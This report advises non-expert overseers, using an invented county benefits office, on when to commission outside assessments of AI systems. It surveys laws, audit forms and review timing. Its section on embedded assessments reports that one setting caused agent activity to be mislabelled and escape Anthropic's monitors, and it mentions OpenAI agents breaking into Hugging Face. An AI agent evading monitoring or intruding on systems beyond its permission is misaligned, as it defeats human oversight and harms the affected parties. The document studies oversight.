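# When to call for an outside assessment of an AI system

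## What an outside assessment is and why to decide in advance when to call one

An outside assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an evaluation by people who did not build, sell or deploy the system and who do not depend on its passing. Comparable checks are routine for company accounts and food supply chains. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous third-party scrutiny than either. Hospitals, local governments and companies run AI systems that they bought from someone else, and the person who answers for such a system is often a board member or office head with no training in AI. In this report, the overseer is the person or body that is responsible for the system's use but lacks the expertise to evaluate it. The vendor sells the system to the overseer's organisation. The developer trains the AI model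 inside it and is sometimes also the vendor.

A vendor's own tests are unlikely to be enough, according to *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a policy document from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. Insiders have access to the relevant material, and internal evaluation was the more mature practice in 2024, but organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. An outsider can also test the system against criteria that the company did not choose, such as whether its outputs discriminate unlawfully. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) separates this from checking whether the system performs as the company claims, within its stated limits. Checking claims may not be sufficient, since they can be true and still leave out what the overseer most needs to know.

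### What the overseer can see

The overseer knows the system from its use and can examine the tasks staff give it, the contract and technical documents, the vendor's notices of new versions, the outputs, and complaints from people the outputs affect. The overseer usually has no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds), the training itself, or the developer's and vendor's in-house tests.

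*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) found a similar division in interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities about buying AI. Five of the cities could not build AI tools themselves. Vendors often withheld weights and training data, and some withheld accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. The figures that vendors did supply were hard to use. One privacy manager described asking a vendor for its R-squared, a standard measure of how closely predictions fit the data, but having no way to tell whether the answer was good. The sample leans towards large cities, so a small office probably has more difficulty. Lay overseers can still measure some things, as one city's staff did when the vendor of a gunshot-detection system supplied no performance evaluations. They devised their own metrics and monitored the system themselves.

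In this invented example, a county benefits office has bought an AI system that reads 4,000 benefit claims a month and recommends a decision on each. A caseworker sees the recommendation and makes the decision. The vendor, a software company, built the system around a large language model from a separate developer. The office's director, a career administrator, is the overseer. The director can count how often caseworkers depart from the recommendations, read the appeals and file the version notices, but cannot tell from these why the system recommends what it does. If it errs on one claim in a hundred, it makes 40 wrong recommendations a month. That is about two a day among some 190 claims, few enough for a busy office to miss.

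### A model and the system around it

The developer's model and the vendor's system are different things, so a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic, regulatory and standards documents and finds that most of them draw the boundary between the two poorly. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The recitals of the EU AI Act make a similar distinction, stating that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need additions such as a user interface. In the county's case, the system includes the vendor's written instructions to the language model, the benefit rules it looks up, any filters on its output, and the screen on which the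 caseworker reads the result.

Any of these parts can be at fault. Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The court blamed the application rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the behaviour. In other cases the problem lies in the model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures, although the data may have remained embedded in the model.

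A developer's published safety tests are therefore weak evidence for the director on whether the system applies the county's income rules correctly. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers developers of the most capable models but not companies that only deploy them, and they say that high-risk settings need their own assessments. They add that an audit of a company using another company's model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on licensed bodies that would check AI systems against stated requirements, ties each evaluation to a defined service or decision process and calls for a new review when the model version changes. The overseer can rely on a finding only within its evaluation boundary, which is the version, use, users and conditions to which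 the finding applies.

### Three forms of assessment

Most outside evaluations of leading AI models have so far used an external interface, usually an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The assessor submits inputs, then records and scores the outputs. For the county, an assessor could submit several hundred made-up claims with known correct answers, including pairs that differ only in the claimant's name. This needs little cooperation from the vendor and tests the system the county uses, but it reveals less about why errors occur. According to research reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), black-box access, which shows a system's outputs but not its workings, is too little for many rigorous audits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around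 a model, which tests of the finished product miss. Apollo is an evaluation organisation with an interest in deeper access, but its point also applies to a benefits system, where a good score this month is no evidence that the vendor will catch a fault next month.

An audit of practices examines those procedures. The auditor checks whether an organisation's records, activities and claims are accurate or meet a standard. At the county's vendor, that would mean asking who tests a new version before release, what happens to error reports, and who can halt an update. A company with tidy procedures can still make a poor product, so an audit of practices does not replace testing. Audits also differ in how much the auditor trusts what the company says. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and at the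 highest, the auditor can rule out material deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the developer, with access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of the developer's own risk assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one at a leading AI developer to March 2026, when one employee of the non-profit evaluator METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting caused agent activity to be mislabelled, making the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a fair argument for having evaluators work inside the developer.

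However, the label covers very different degrees of access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI followed in November with pilots by four organisations. One of them, Transluce, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access were not comparable to an employee's. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A county cannot send its own assessor into a large AI developer, but it can read what embedded assessors publish, and should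 check what they were able to see before relying on it.

### Four timings

Charnock and colleagues prefer to have assessors continuously present at developers because, they argue, internal systems change too fast for occasional visits. For cases where that is not feasible, they describe four ways to time a review: ad hoc, periodic, event-based and unannounced. They are writing about developers, but someone overseeing a purchased system faces the same choice and can seldom afford a resident assessor.

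Ad hoc reviews happen case by case, with no commitment to repeat them. They are easy to arrange, which makes them useful for trying out a new kind of review and for building trust. METR's first visit to Anthropic was an ad hoc review. The drawbacks are long gaps between reviews, the need for a new agreement each time, and disagreement over whether another review is due. There is also a selection effect, because a developer may be more willing to commission a review when it expects good news.

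A made-up case shows how this misleads. Ten vendors each sell one system, and three of the systems have a serious fault. Two of the vendors with faulty systems suspect the fault and don't commission an assessment, while the other eight vendors do. The assessors examine eight systems and, if they miss nothing, find one fault. Anyone reading their reports would put the rate of serious faults at one in eight, when it is three in ten, even if every report were honest. Charnock and colleagues raise this effect as a possibility but do not measure it. The incentive is clear enough, though, and overseers have it too. A director who argued for buying a system has reasons to invite scrutiny while things go well and to delay it when they do not.

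Periodic reviews, say every three months, remove that discretion. They let an assessor check whether earlier faults are gone and compare results over time. But a review may fall when nothing has changed, or just before something does, and each one costs money. A known date also gives people time to prepare. Hospital accreditation, in which outside surveyors inspect a hospital against set standards, offers some evidence of this. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, a time-series analysis of one hospital, reports that performance rose sharply before the survey and dropped immediately afterwards. The survey had a significant negative effect on the subsequent trend in 48% of the quality measures and a positive one in 4%, though some benefit persisted.

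The obvious remedy is to arrive unannounced, as inspectors of food and drug factories do. Charnock and colleagues expect random spot checks to show normal conditions and encourage good practice all year, but they also warn of the cost of arranging access and staff at short notice. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* summarises a Danish trial by Ehlers and colleagues, which found unannounced surveys no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems. The trial did not examine their effect on a hospital's safety culture, so they might still encourage good practice between visits. For the county, a cheaper option is to have an assessor pick a past month at random and re-examine its claims, provided the office has kept the records.

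Event-based reviews take place after a type of event agreed beforehand, such as a serious incident or a change to what the system is allowed to do. Scarce assessors can go where the risk has changed, and the scope of the review can match the event. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour during the break-in. This approach depends on someone defining the events precisely and reporting them honestly, and some events come to light only after they have caused harm.

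The four combine well. Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews as an interim baseline, plus reviews triggered by events. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar mix and add automated monitoring, because an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Fixing the conditions first

An event-based review depends on triggers, which are observable conditions, written down in advance, that oblige the overseer to take a stated step. If the condition is a number, the value at which it takes effect is the threshold. Writing triggers down early matters more for an overseer than for an expert. When appeals rise, an expert can judge on the day whether the rise points to a fault in the system, but the county director can't, and would be under pressure from a backlog and a vendor's reassurances. Months earlier, the director can get advice and decide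 which observations should be triggers while no result is at stake.

Clinical trials work on this principle. Before the data arrive, investigators set out in the protocol which outcomes count and when an independent data monitoring committee will look at the accumulating results, often with numerical boundaries for stopping. Someone who has already seen the results can too easily find a reason to move the boundary. In software incident response, well-run teams let the engineer on duty declare an incident and wake a specialist on suspicion alone, before anyone knows the cause, and don't blame the engineer if the alarm proves false. That discretion is compatible with binding rules if the written triggers set a minimum. The county director must call for an assessment when a trigger fires, but the director or a caseworker may also call for one when something looks wrong and no trigger has fired.

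## Finding out which outside assessments the law or the developer's policy already requires

Before choosing triggers, an overseer should find out whether outsiders have already examined the system or the model inside it, and whether a law will soon require someone to. Some of the work the county director would pay for may already exist, though the outsiders who did it may have been answering a different question from the director's.

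The director can start by asking the vendor which developer's model the system uses, and which version. The developer's website should have the report published with that version and the company's safety framework, which describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. For each outside assessment, the director should note who carried it out, which version they examined, what question they had to answer and what triggered the assessment. The trigger helps the director judge whether to expect another. Some duties begin on a date, others when a company reaches a certain size or releases a model, and a few after an incident or a large change. If the developer arranged the assessment voluntarily, it may not arrange another.

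### The European rule and its exemptions

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. A provider can use Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that it meets those duties, though following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing is optional, so the director should first check whether the developer has signed.

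A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market, and again after certain changes. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model as part of that assessment, in addition to the company's own staff. Most models therefore need an outside evaluation before release, but there are two exemptions.

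One exemption from external evaluation applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory makes this comparison itself, based largely on benchmark scores and known differences between the two models. The reference model can be one that went on the market before the Code was published, provided the signatory knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It may therefore never have had an outside evaluation. A developer could have released an older model without external testing, judge a newer one similarly safe, and release that without external testing too. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for the exemption on help with biological weapons but not on cyberattacks. A developer that reports an external evaluation should thus be able to name the risks it covered.

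The other exemption applies when the signatory looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must have started early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It may still release the model, but must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This concession is reasonable while assessors are scarce, but it means a signatory can comply fully with the Code without an outside evaluation, so the director should ask which exemption the developer relied on.

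If an evaluation took place, the director can compare it with some standards in the Code. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. The signatory must give them adequate access, information and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The signatory must not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission. A three-day evaluation may still be useful, but the developer should be able to explain why three days were enough.

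Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks of its own model. A recital confirms that the chapter is relevant only to providers of such models "and not AI systems", although a provider should consider the software that others may build its model into. The county's vendor therefore has no duty under Appendix 3.5 to have its benefits system evaluated.

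The AI Act also lets regulators start an evaluation themselves. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Article 92 then allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The AI Office can also evaluate a model without an alert when the information it has obtained from the developer is not enough to judge compliance.

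Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these powers apply from 2 August 2026. The panel may send an alert and the Commission may act on it, but neither has to. A fault confined to one office's benefit decisions would be unlikely to count as a risk at EU level.

### American audit laws

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of companies that have large revenues and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further by requiring the very largest companies to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), which in this bill is a body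 licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess how developers manage catastrophic risk.

| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
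| Assessor | Independent third party | Independent third party | Licensed IVO, as well as the yearly auditor |
| Question | Did the developer comply with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's control of risk adequate? |
| Regular timing | Yearly from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after the developer first qualifies, if later | Yearly, starting one year after enactment or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, if later | A report at least every six months, once licensed IVOs are available |
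| Events that set off a further assessment | None | None | An official's order, for example after an incident or a substantial modification; new information that overturns an earlier finding |

In Illinois, whether a company comes under the audit duty depends on its size, and when it must be audited depends on the calendar. A developer that first qualifies on 1 January 2029 would come under the duty on 1 April. Neither a new model release nor an incident brings an audit forward, although the developer has to report serious incidents to the state.

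To keep the auditor independent, the Illinois General Assembly barred the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and barred the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The audit report must describe the method, the kind of information reviewed and any material deviations from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which are what a county director would read. Neither is due before 2028.

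Enforcement is fairly light for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit rule covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first penalty would be at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, so a county that relied on a developer's false statement could not sue under this law.

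The table's third row matters most to anyone reading an audit report. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test for cyberattack capability once a year, and does so. An auditor who checks compliance would find nothing wrong, but an IVO could conclude that a yearly test is too rare for a model that changes every month. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed by an advocate of IVOs, complains that the state laws leave developers "grading their own homework" and describes independent verification as a crash test of the product. In Illinois an outsider will check compliance, so the complaint is overstated there, but the developer does largely write the standard.

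The op-ed's crash-test comparison, which was made about an earlier draft bill from the same sponsors, also suggests more than the FRONTIER Act would guarantee. The bill directs an IVO to assess the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and remedies, but it does not prescribe a particular test. An applicant for a licence must set out the benchmarks and methods it would use, and these may well include tests of the model. A developer meets the bill's standard for acceptable risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a favourable report would not necessarily mean that the risk is low.

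Unlike the Illinois law, the bill provides for assessments after events. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order one at any time to check earlier findings, to see whether the developer had made the recommended corrections, or to follow a significant change in risk. If an IVO concluded that its earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer. The bill's publication rule covers the regular reports but not these supplements, so a county could rely on a published favourable report for months after the IVO had withdrawn its conclusion, and might not learn of the change until the next regular report.

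None of this binds anyone yet. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to House committees on 23 July and lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If Congress acts, it may change which report a director should look for. Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent, including on audits. The sponsors' earlier draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call. She also notes an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

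California chose to build up a supply of assessors first. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The law establishes IVOs to assess AI models and systems, and sets requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. It sets no date, size threshold or triggering event at which a company must use one. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports. The registry may help the county find an assessor, but an auditor's listing there is not evidence that anyone has assessed the county's system.

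Details of these new laws are easy to get wrong. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an online summary, describes a new state commission that designates the IVOs, but the senator's office places the scheme under the existing Government Operations Agency. Legislators amended the bill several times, most recently in late August. A director who needs to rely on a detail should check it in the enacted text or have the county's lawyer do so.

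Connecticut enacted SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026). Under the law's pilot scheme, the state's Department of Consumer Protection may, from 1 July 2027, approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check whether AI systems meet set safety benchmarks, including protection against injury, property damage and breaches of privacy. Each IVO must sign an agreement with the state covering its scope, methods and reporting, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*. The pilot appears to create approved assessors without obliging companies to hire them. Its benchmarks concern more everyday harms than the Illinois definition of catastrophe does, so its results could be worth following even in other states.

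### What the developer's own policy promises

Developers can also commit themselves to outside evaluation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish and revise a safety framework, so the director should read the current version and note its date. The director should look for a firm condition, which is an event that obliges the company to bring in outside evaluators whether or not it wants to at the time.

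Two invented sentences show the difference between a firm commitment and a discretionary one. "An independent evaluator will test every new model for cyberattack capability before release" specifies which models will be tested, for what and by when, so an outsider could later check whether it happened. "We will seek external input as appropriate" lets the company decide when input is appropriate, so it could go a year without consulting anyone and still have kept its word. Phrases such as "where feasible" and "if we judge it necessary" have the same effect. A company may have good reasons to keep its options open, but an overseer can't rely on such phrases when planning.

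The Code of Practice contains both firm and discretionary wording. Appendix 3.5 is firm, with stated exemptions. The provision on checking security measures calls for "regular independent external security reviews as appropriate", and only where the signatory's own expertise is inadequate. The Code also asks each signatory to describe whether and how outside bodies such as governments influence its decision to go ahead with a model, other than through the results of external evaluations. A signatory could meet that request by saying that these bodies have no influence.

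From 2028, Illinois law will require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an auditor can check a firm promise of outside evaluation and the attorney general can enforce it. A vague promise will be hard to check or enforce. The law requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but it sets no minimum number of evaluations and doesn't say when they must happen. A cautious company therefore has a reason to promise less. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the director should then compare the old and new passages on external evaluation.

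A developer's record is often more informative than its promises. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the Illinois law requires it to publish a report that includes how much third-party evaluators were involved. The law takes effect in January 2027, a year before the first audits are due. It does not require an outside assessment for each release, so a developer could lawfully report that no third-party evaluators were involved.

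Voluntary arrangements should be read the same way. OpenAI's embedded pilots and METR's access to Anthropic do not require either company to have outsiders examine the version that the county's vendor installs next spring. If the director's plan depends on such an evaluation, the contract should require the vendor to notify the county if it has not taken place.

### What these assessments leave out

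The county's problem falls outside almost all of these duties. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier models, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that all three focus narrowly on those models and the most severe harms. The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

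Suppose the county's caseworkers follow all 40 wrong recommendations that a 1% error rate produces each month, and each one costs a claimant $5,000. The losses would total $2.4 million a year and take more than 400 years to reach $1 billion. Even then they would not count, because they would not come from a single incident and a wrongly refused benefit is not on the list. The definition also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The developer could pass every audit in this section while the county kept refusing valid claims because the vendor's software looks up last year's income limits.

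Some laws apply based on how an organisation uses AI. Connecticut's SB 5, for instance, regulates AI in employment decisions, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an existing California duty to compile an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. That inventory can show that a system exists, but listing a system doesn't test it. The duty also concerns state agencies, so it wouldn't cover a county office.

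There is still a good case for concentrating on the largest developers. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the federal bill, argues for covering only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, so that smaller firms can spend their time on new products. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Edly-Allen wants safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs. Her argument about timing is stronger, because nobody can sensibly wait for a biological attack to learn that a model helps with one. A benefits office, by contrast, can find errors by counting appeals and correct them afterwards, though the errors do real harm to claimants.

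One model may also sit inside thousands of products, and only its developer has full access to it. A single thorough assessment at the developer can find a dangerous capability that no downstream overseer could test for. Qualified assessors are scarce, so it makes sense to send them first where one failure could kill many people. MultiState notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field time to build the expertise that Illinois will require, and the European exemption for failed searches for an assessor allows for the same shortage. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that licensing IVOs keeps the rules flexible, because the law doesn't have to set technical standards that will soon be out of date.

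These arguments justify the order of priority, but the county's own system still goes unexamined. The thresholds are also unlikely to drop to cover smaller companies, because the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise them by regulation but not lower them. The director's file on the benefits system may end up with a recent outside evaluation of the developer's model for cyberattack risk but no outside assessment of the vendor's product.

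## Deciding from the use alone whether to call before the system starts

Most legal duties don't apply to the county's benefits system, so the director has to decide whether to commission an assessment. The director can make much of that decision before seeing any evidence about the product, based on what the system will do, to whom, and what happens to those people if it is wrong. The director probably knows these things better than the vendor does.

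For some uses, waiting for a fault to appear is a poor plan. By the time the office's figures show a rise in appeals, a wrongly refused claimant may have lost their home. Some claimants never appeal, so the figures may not include their losses. The system is also harder to stop once the office has moved staff to other work.

### Two questions about any use

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* gives two questions to answer before hiring an independent verification organization (IVO): whether the system needs evaluation in this particular use and, if so, whether an IVO has to do it. Because a county can hire other kinds of outsider, the director's second question is whether the evaluator needs to be independent. The paper accepts that a developer's internal tests, or proof that a system complies with an industry's existing rules,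 can sometimes be enough.

The answers depend more on the use than on the model. In the paper's example, one model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, and only the screening may warrant an IVO. An applicant who is wrongly rejected may never learn why, and the employer never meets them. An employee sees a bad email draft and can fix it before sending it.

A use can also need evaluation without needing an outsider. If a parks department uses AI to forecast how many mowers it will need, its own staff should compare the forecasts with last summer's records, since a poor evaluation would do little harm.

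### The criteria one by one

The paper's criteria are written for lawmakers and have no weights or cut-offs, but an overseer can still use them as a list of things to find out.

The case for calling before the system starts is stronger when its mistakes could cause severe or irreversible harm. A hospital can rebook an appointment that its scheduling tool cancelled by mistake, but if a tool that ranks scans by urgency puts a cancer patient at the back of the queue, the patient can't get the lost months back. Some harms may look reversible when they aren't. If a system wrongly stops someone's benefits for three months, the county can repay the money, but that doesn't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

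A system that handles sensitive data, such as medical notes, immigration status or criminal records, can do harm even if every recommendation it makes is correct, because the data may leak or reach staff who should not see it. An assessor may therefore need to examine where the data goes as well as how accurate the outputs are.

**Autonomy** is how much the system does before a person can stop it. Having a person in the process is little evidence that errors will be caught. Suppose the system makes 40 wrong recommendations in a trial run on 4,000 claims, and caseworkers overrule it 20 times. Even if every overruling corrects an error, half the errors get through.

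A system that applies a rule incorrectly repeats the mistake on every matching claim in the county, while a caseworker who misunderstands the rule gets only their own cases wrong. Mistakes also do more damage to people with no savings, poor health or little English, who are less able to absorb or challenge them.

**Ability to contest decisions.** A driver who receives a parking fine with a photograph can see the evidence and dispute it, but a job applicant can't contest a ranking that nobody disclosed. A right of appeal is most useful when the person knows the reason for the decision, has time to respond, and gets a reviewer who looks at the case afresh.

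The adequacy of existing oversight bears most directly on whether the evaluator needs to be independent. If a medical device regulator has already examined a scan-reading tool for the same use, a hospital board may need only a local check. But an overseer should confirm that the existing watchdog can do its job. The paper recounts a case from Escher, Banovic and Green (2026) in which Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general, who had authority over the agency, asked for data, the agency failed to supply it credibly, completely and on time, which impeded later audits.

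### What clinical trials add

In medicine, people have long had to choose which experiments deserve extra outside scrutiny. Some trials have a data monitoring committee that advises the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) whether to continue, change or stop it. Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees in 1967, reasoning that people closely involved in a trial may not be fully objective about emerging problems.

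Most trials do without one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends limiting committees to higher-risk trials, because they add complexity and use resources. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) advises sponsors to consider one when:

- an interim result could make it unethical to continue;
- there is a particular safety concern from the outset, such as an invasive procedure;
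- earlier evidence suggests that the treatment may be seriously toxic;
- the participants are fragile or vulnerable, such as children or the very elderly;
- the participants are at high risk of death or serious harm, even if the trial studies something milder;
- the trial is large, long and spread over several centres.

FDA's 2024 draft revision, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, "strongly recommends" a committee if participants are at risk of serious illness or death. It adds limited experience in a therapeutic area as a reason to have one. FDA says the draft is not in effect, so the 2006 guidance remains the final version.

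Several of these reasons also apply to AI systems. Trouble with the same product in another county is like early evidence of toxicity, and a vendor's first benefits system is a case of limited experience. The advice to consider the participants' own risk, even when the trial studies something mild, is especially useful. Even if a chatbot only answers questions about deadlines, a wrong answer can be disastrous for someone facing eviction.

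The 2024 draft also explains why some harms are hard to recognise from inside. For some events, such as agranulocytosis, a dangerous shortage of white blood cells, a single case is enough to suggest that a drug was the cause. Heart attacks among older patients happen anyway, so someone has to compare how often they occur in patients who did and did not receive the drug. A wrongly refused claim is more like the heart attack. Caseworkers refused some valid claims before the county bought any software, so no single refusal shows that the system is at fault. The case for an outside assessment is therefore stronger when a use produces errors that look like ordinary human errors than when its errors are obvious.

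The analogy also weakens because a trial committee can compare results for treated and untreated patients, and the numerical rules for stopping a trial usually depend on that comparison. The county has no untreated group unless it creates one, for instance by having caseworkers decide a random share of claims without seeing the recommendation. FDA's concern for a trial's scientific credibility hardly applies either. A committee lets the sponsor change the trial's design without knowing the interim results, but a benefits office has no reason to avoid knowing its own error rate.

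A data monitoring committee also differs in timing, because it watches a trial that is already running. A separate institutional review board judges beforehand whether the risks are reasonable, so it is the closer model for an assessment before launch, though FDA's list still helps the director pick out risky uses. Under the 2006 guidance, committees are also generally unnecessary early in a product's development. The county should not copy that, because its system would affect 4,000 claimants in the first month.

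FDA rules require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research in which investigators may enrol patients without their consent. Benefit claimants also seldom get to choose whether software assesses them, so the case for outside scrutiny may be stronger for them than for volunteers in an ordinary trial.

### How public bodies turn context into a duty

Of the public bodies considered here, the Government of Canada has the most explicit scheme. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four impact levels according to their effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things. The levels range from I, where effects are usually reversible and brief, to IV, where they are often irreversible and perpetual.

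Departments find the level by filling in a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% puts a system at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III, and anything higher at level IV.

The level determines how much peer review the department must arrange. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires no review at level I, at least one expert at levels II and III, and at least two experts with independent reports at level IV. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. The guide recommends reviewers from outside the department and treats payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest to disclose and manage. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

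Peer reviewers in this scheme mostly read. They check the questionnaire and supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", and they get access to the model where possible. They might confirm that a department has a process for updating its benefit rules but miss that the system uses last year's income limits. The department can also reject their recommendations if it gives a reason. A county that borrows the Canadian levels should add a test of the system itself.

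The US government uses a list of purposes instead of a score. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo for federal agencies, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, or access to employment and government services. OMB presumes that certain purposes meet the definition, including deciding claims for critical federal benefits and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency official who disagrees and wants to skip the safeguards has to put that in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision.

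The memo requires an agency to test a high-impact system and complete an impact assessment before using it. Agencies without access to the model can test it by submitting queries and studying the answers, as an outside assessor of the county's system could. The memo also requires monitoring, trained operators, and human review and appeals where appropriate. Someone who did not work on the system's development must review the impact assessment. This reviewer may be candid but works for the agency that wants the system, so the review is not an outside assessment.

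An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement on the grounds that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Despite these exceptions, the basic approach has continued from the Biden administration into the Trump administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both administrations' memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia.

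The US and Canadian rules treat pilots differently. OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. Canada's rule covers any pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. The Canadian rule suits the county better, because a claimant wrongly refused during a pilot loses as much money as one wrongly refused after the full launch. The office can test the system freely on old claims if nobody acts on the results.

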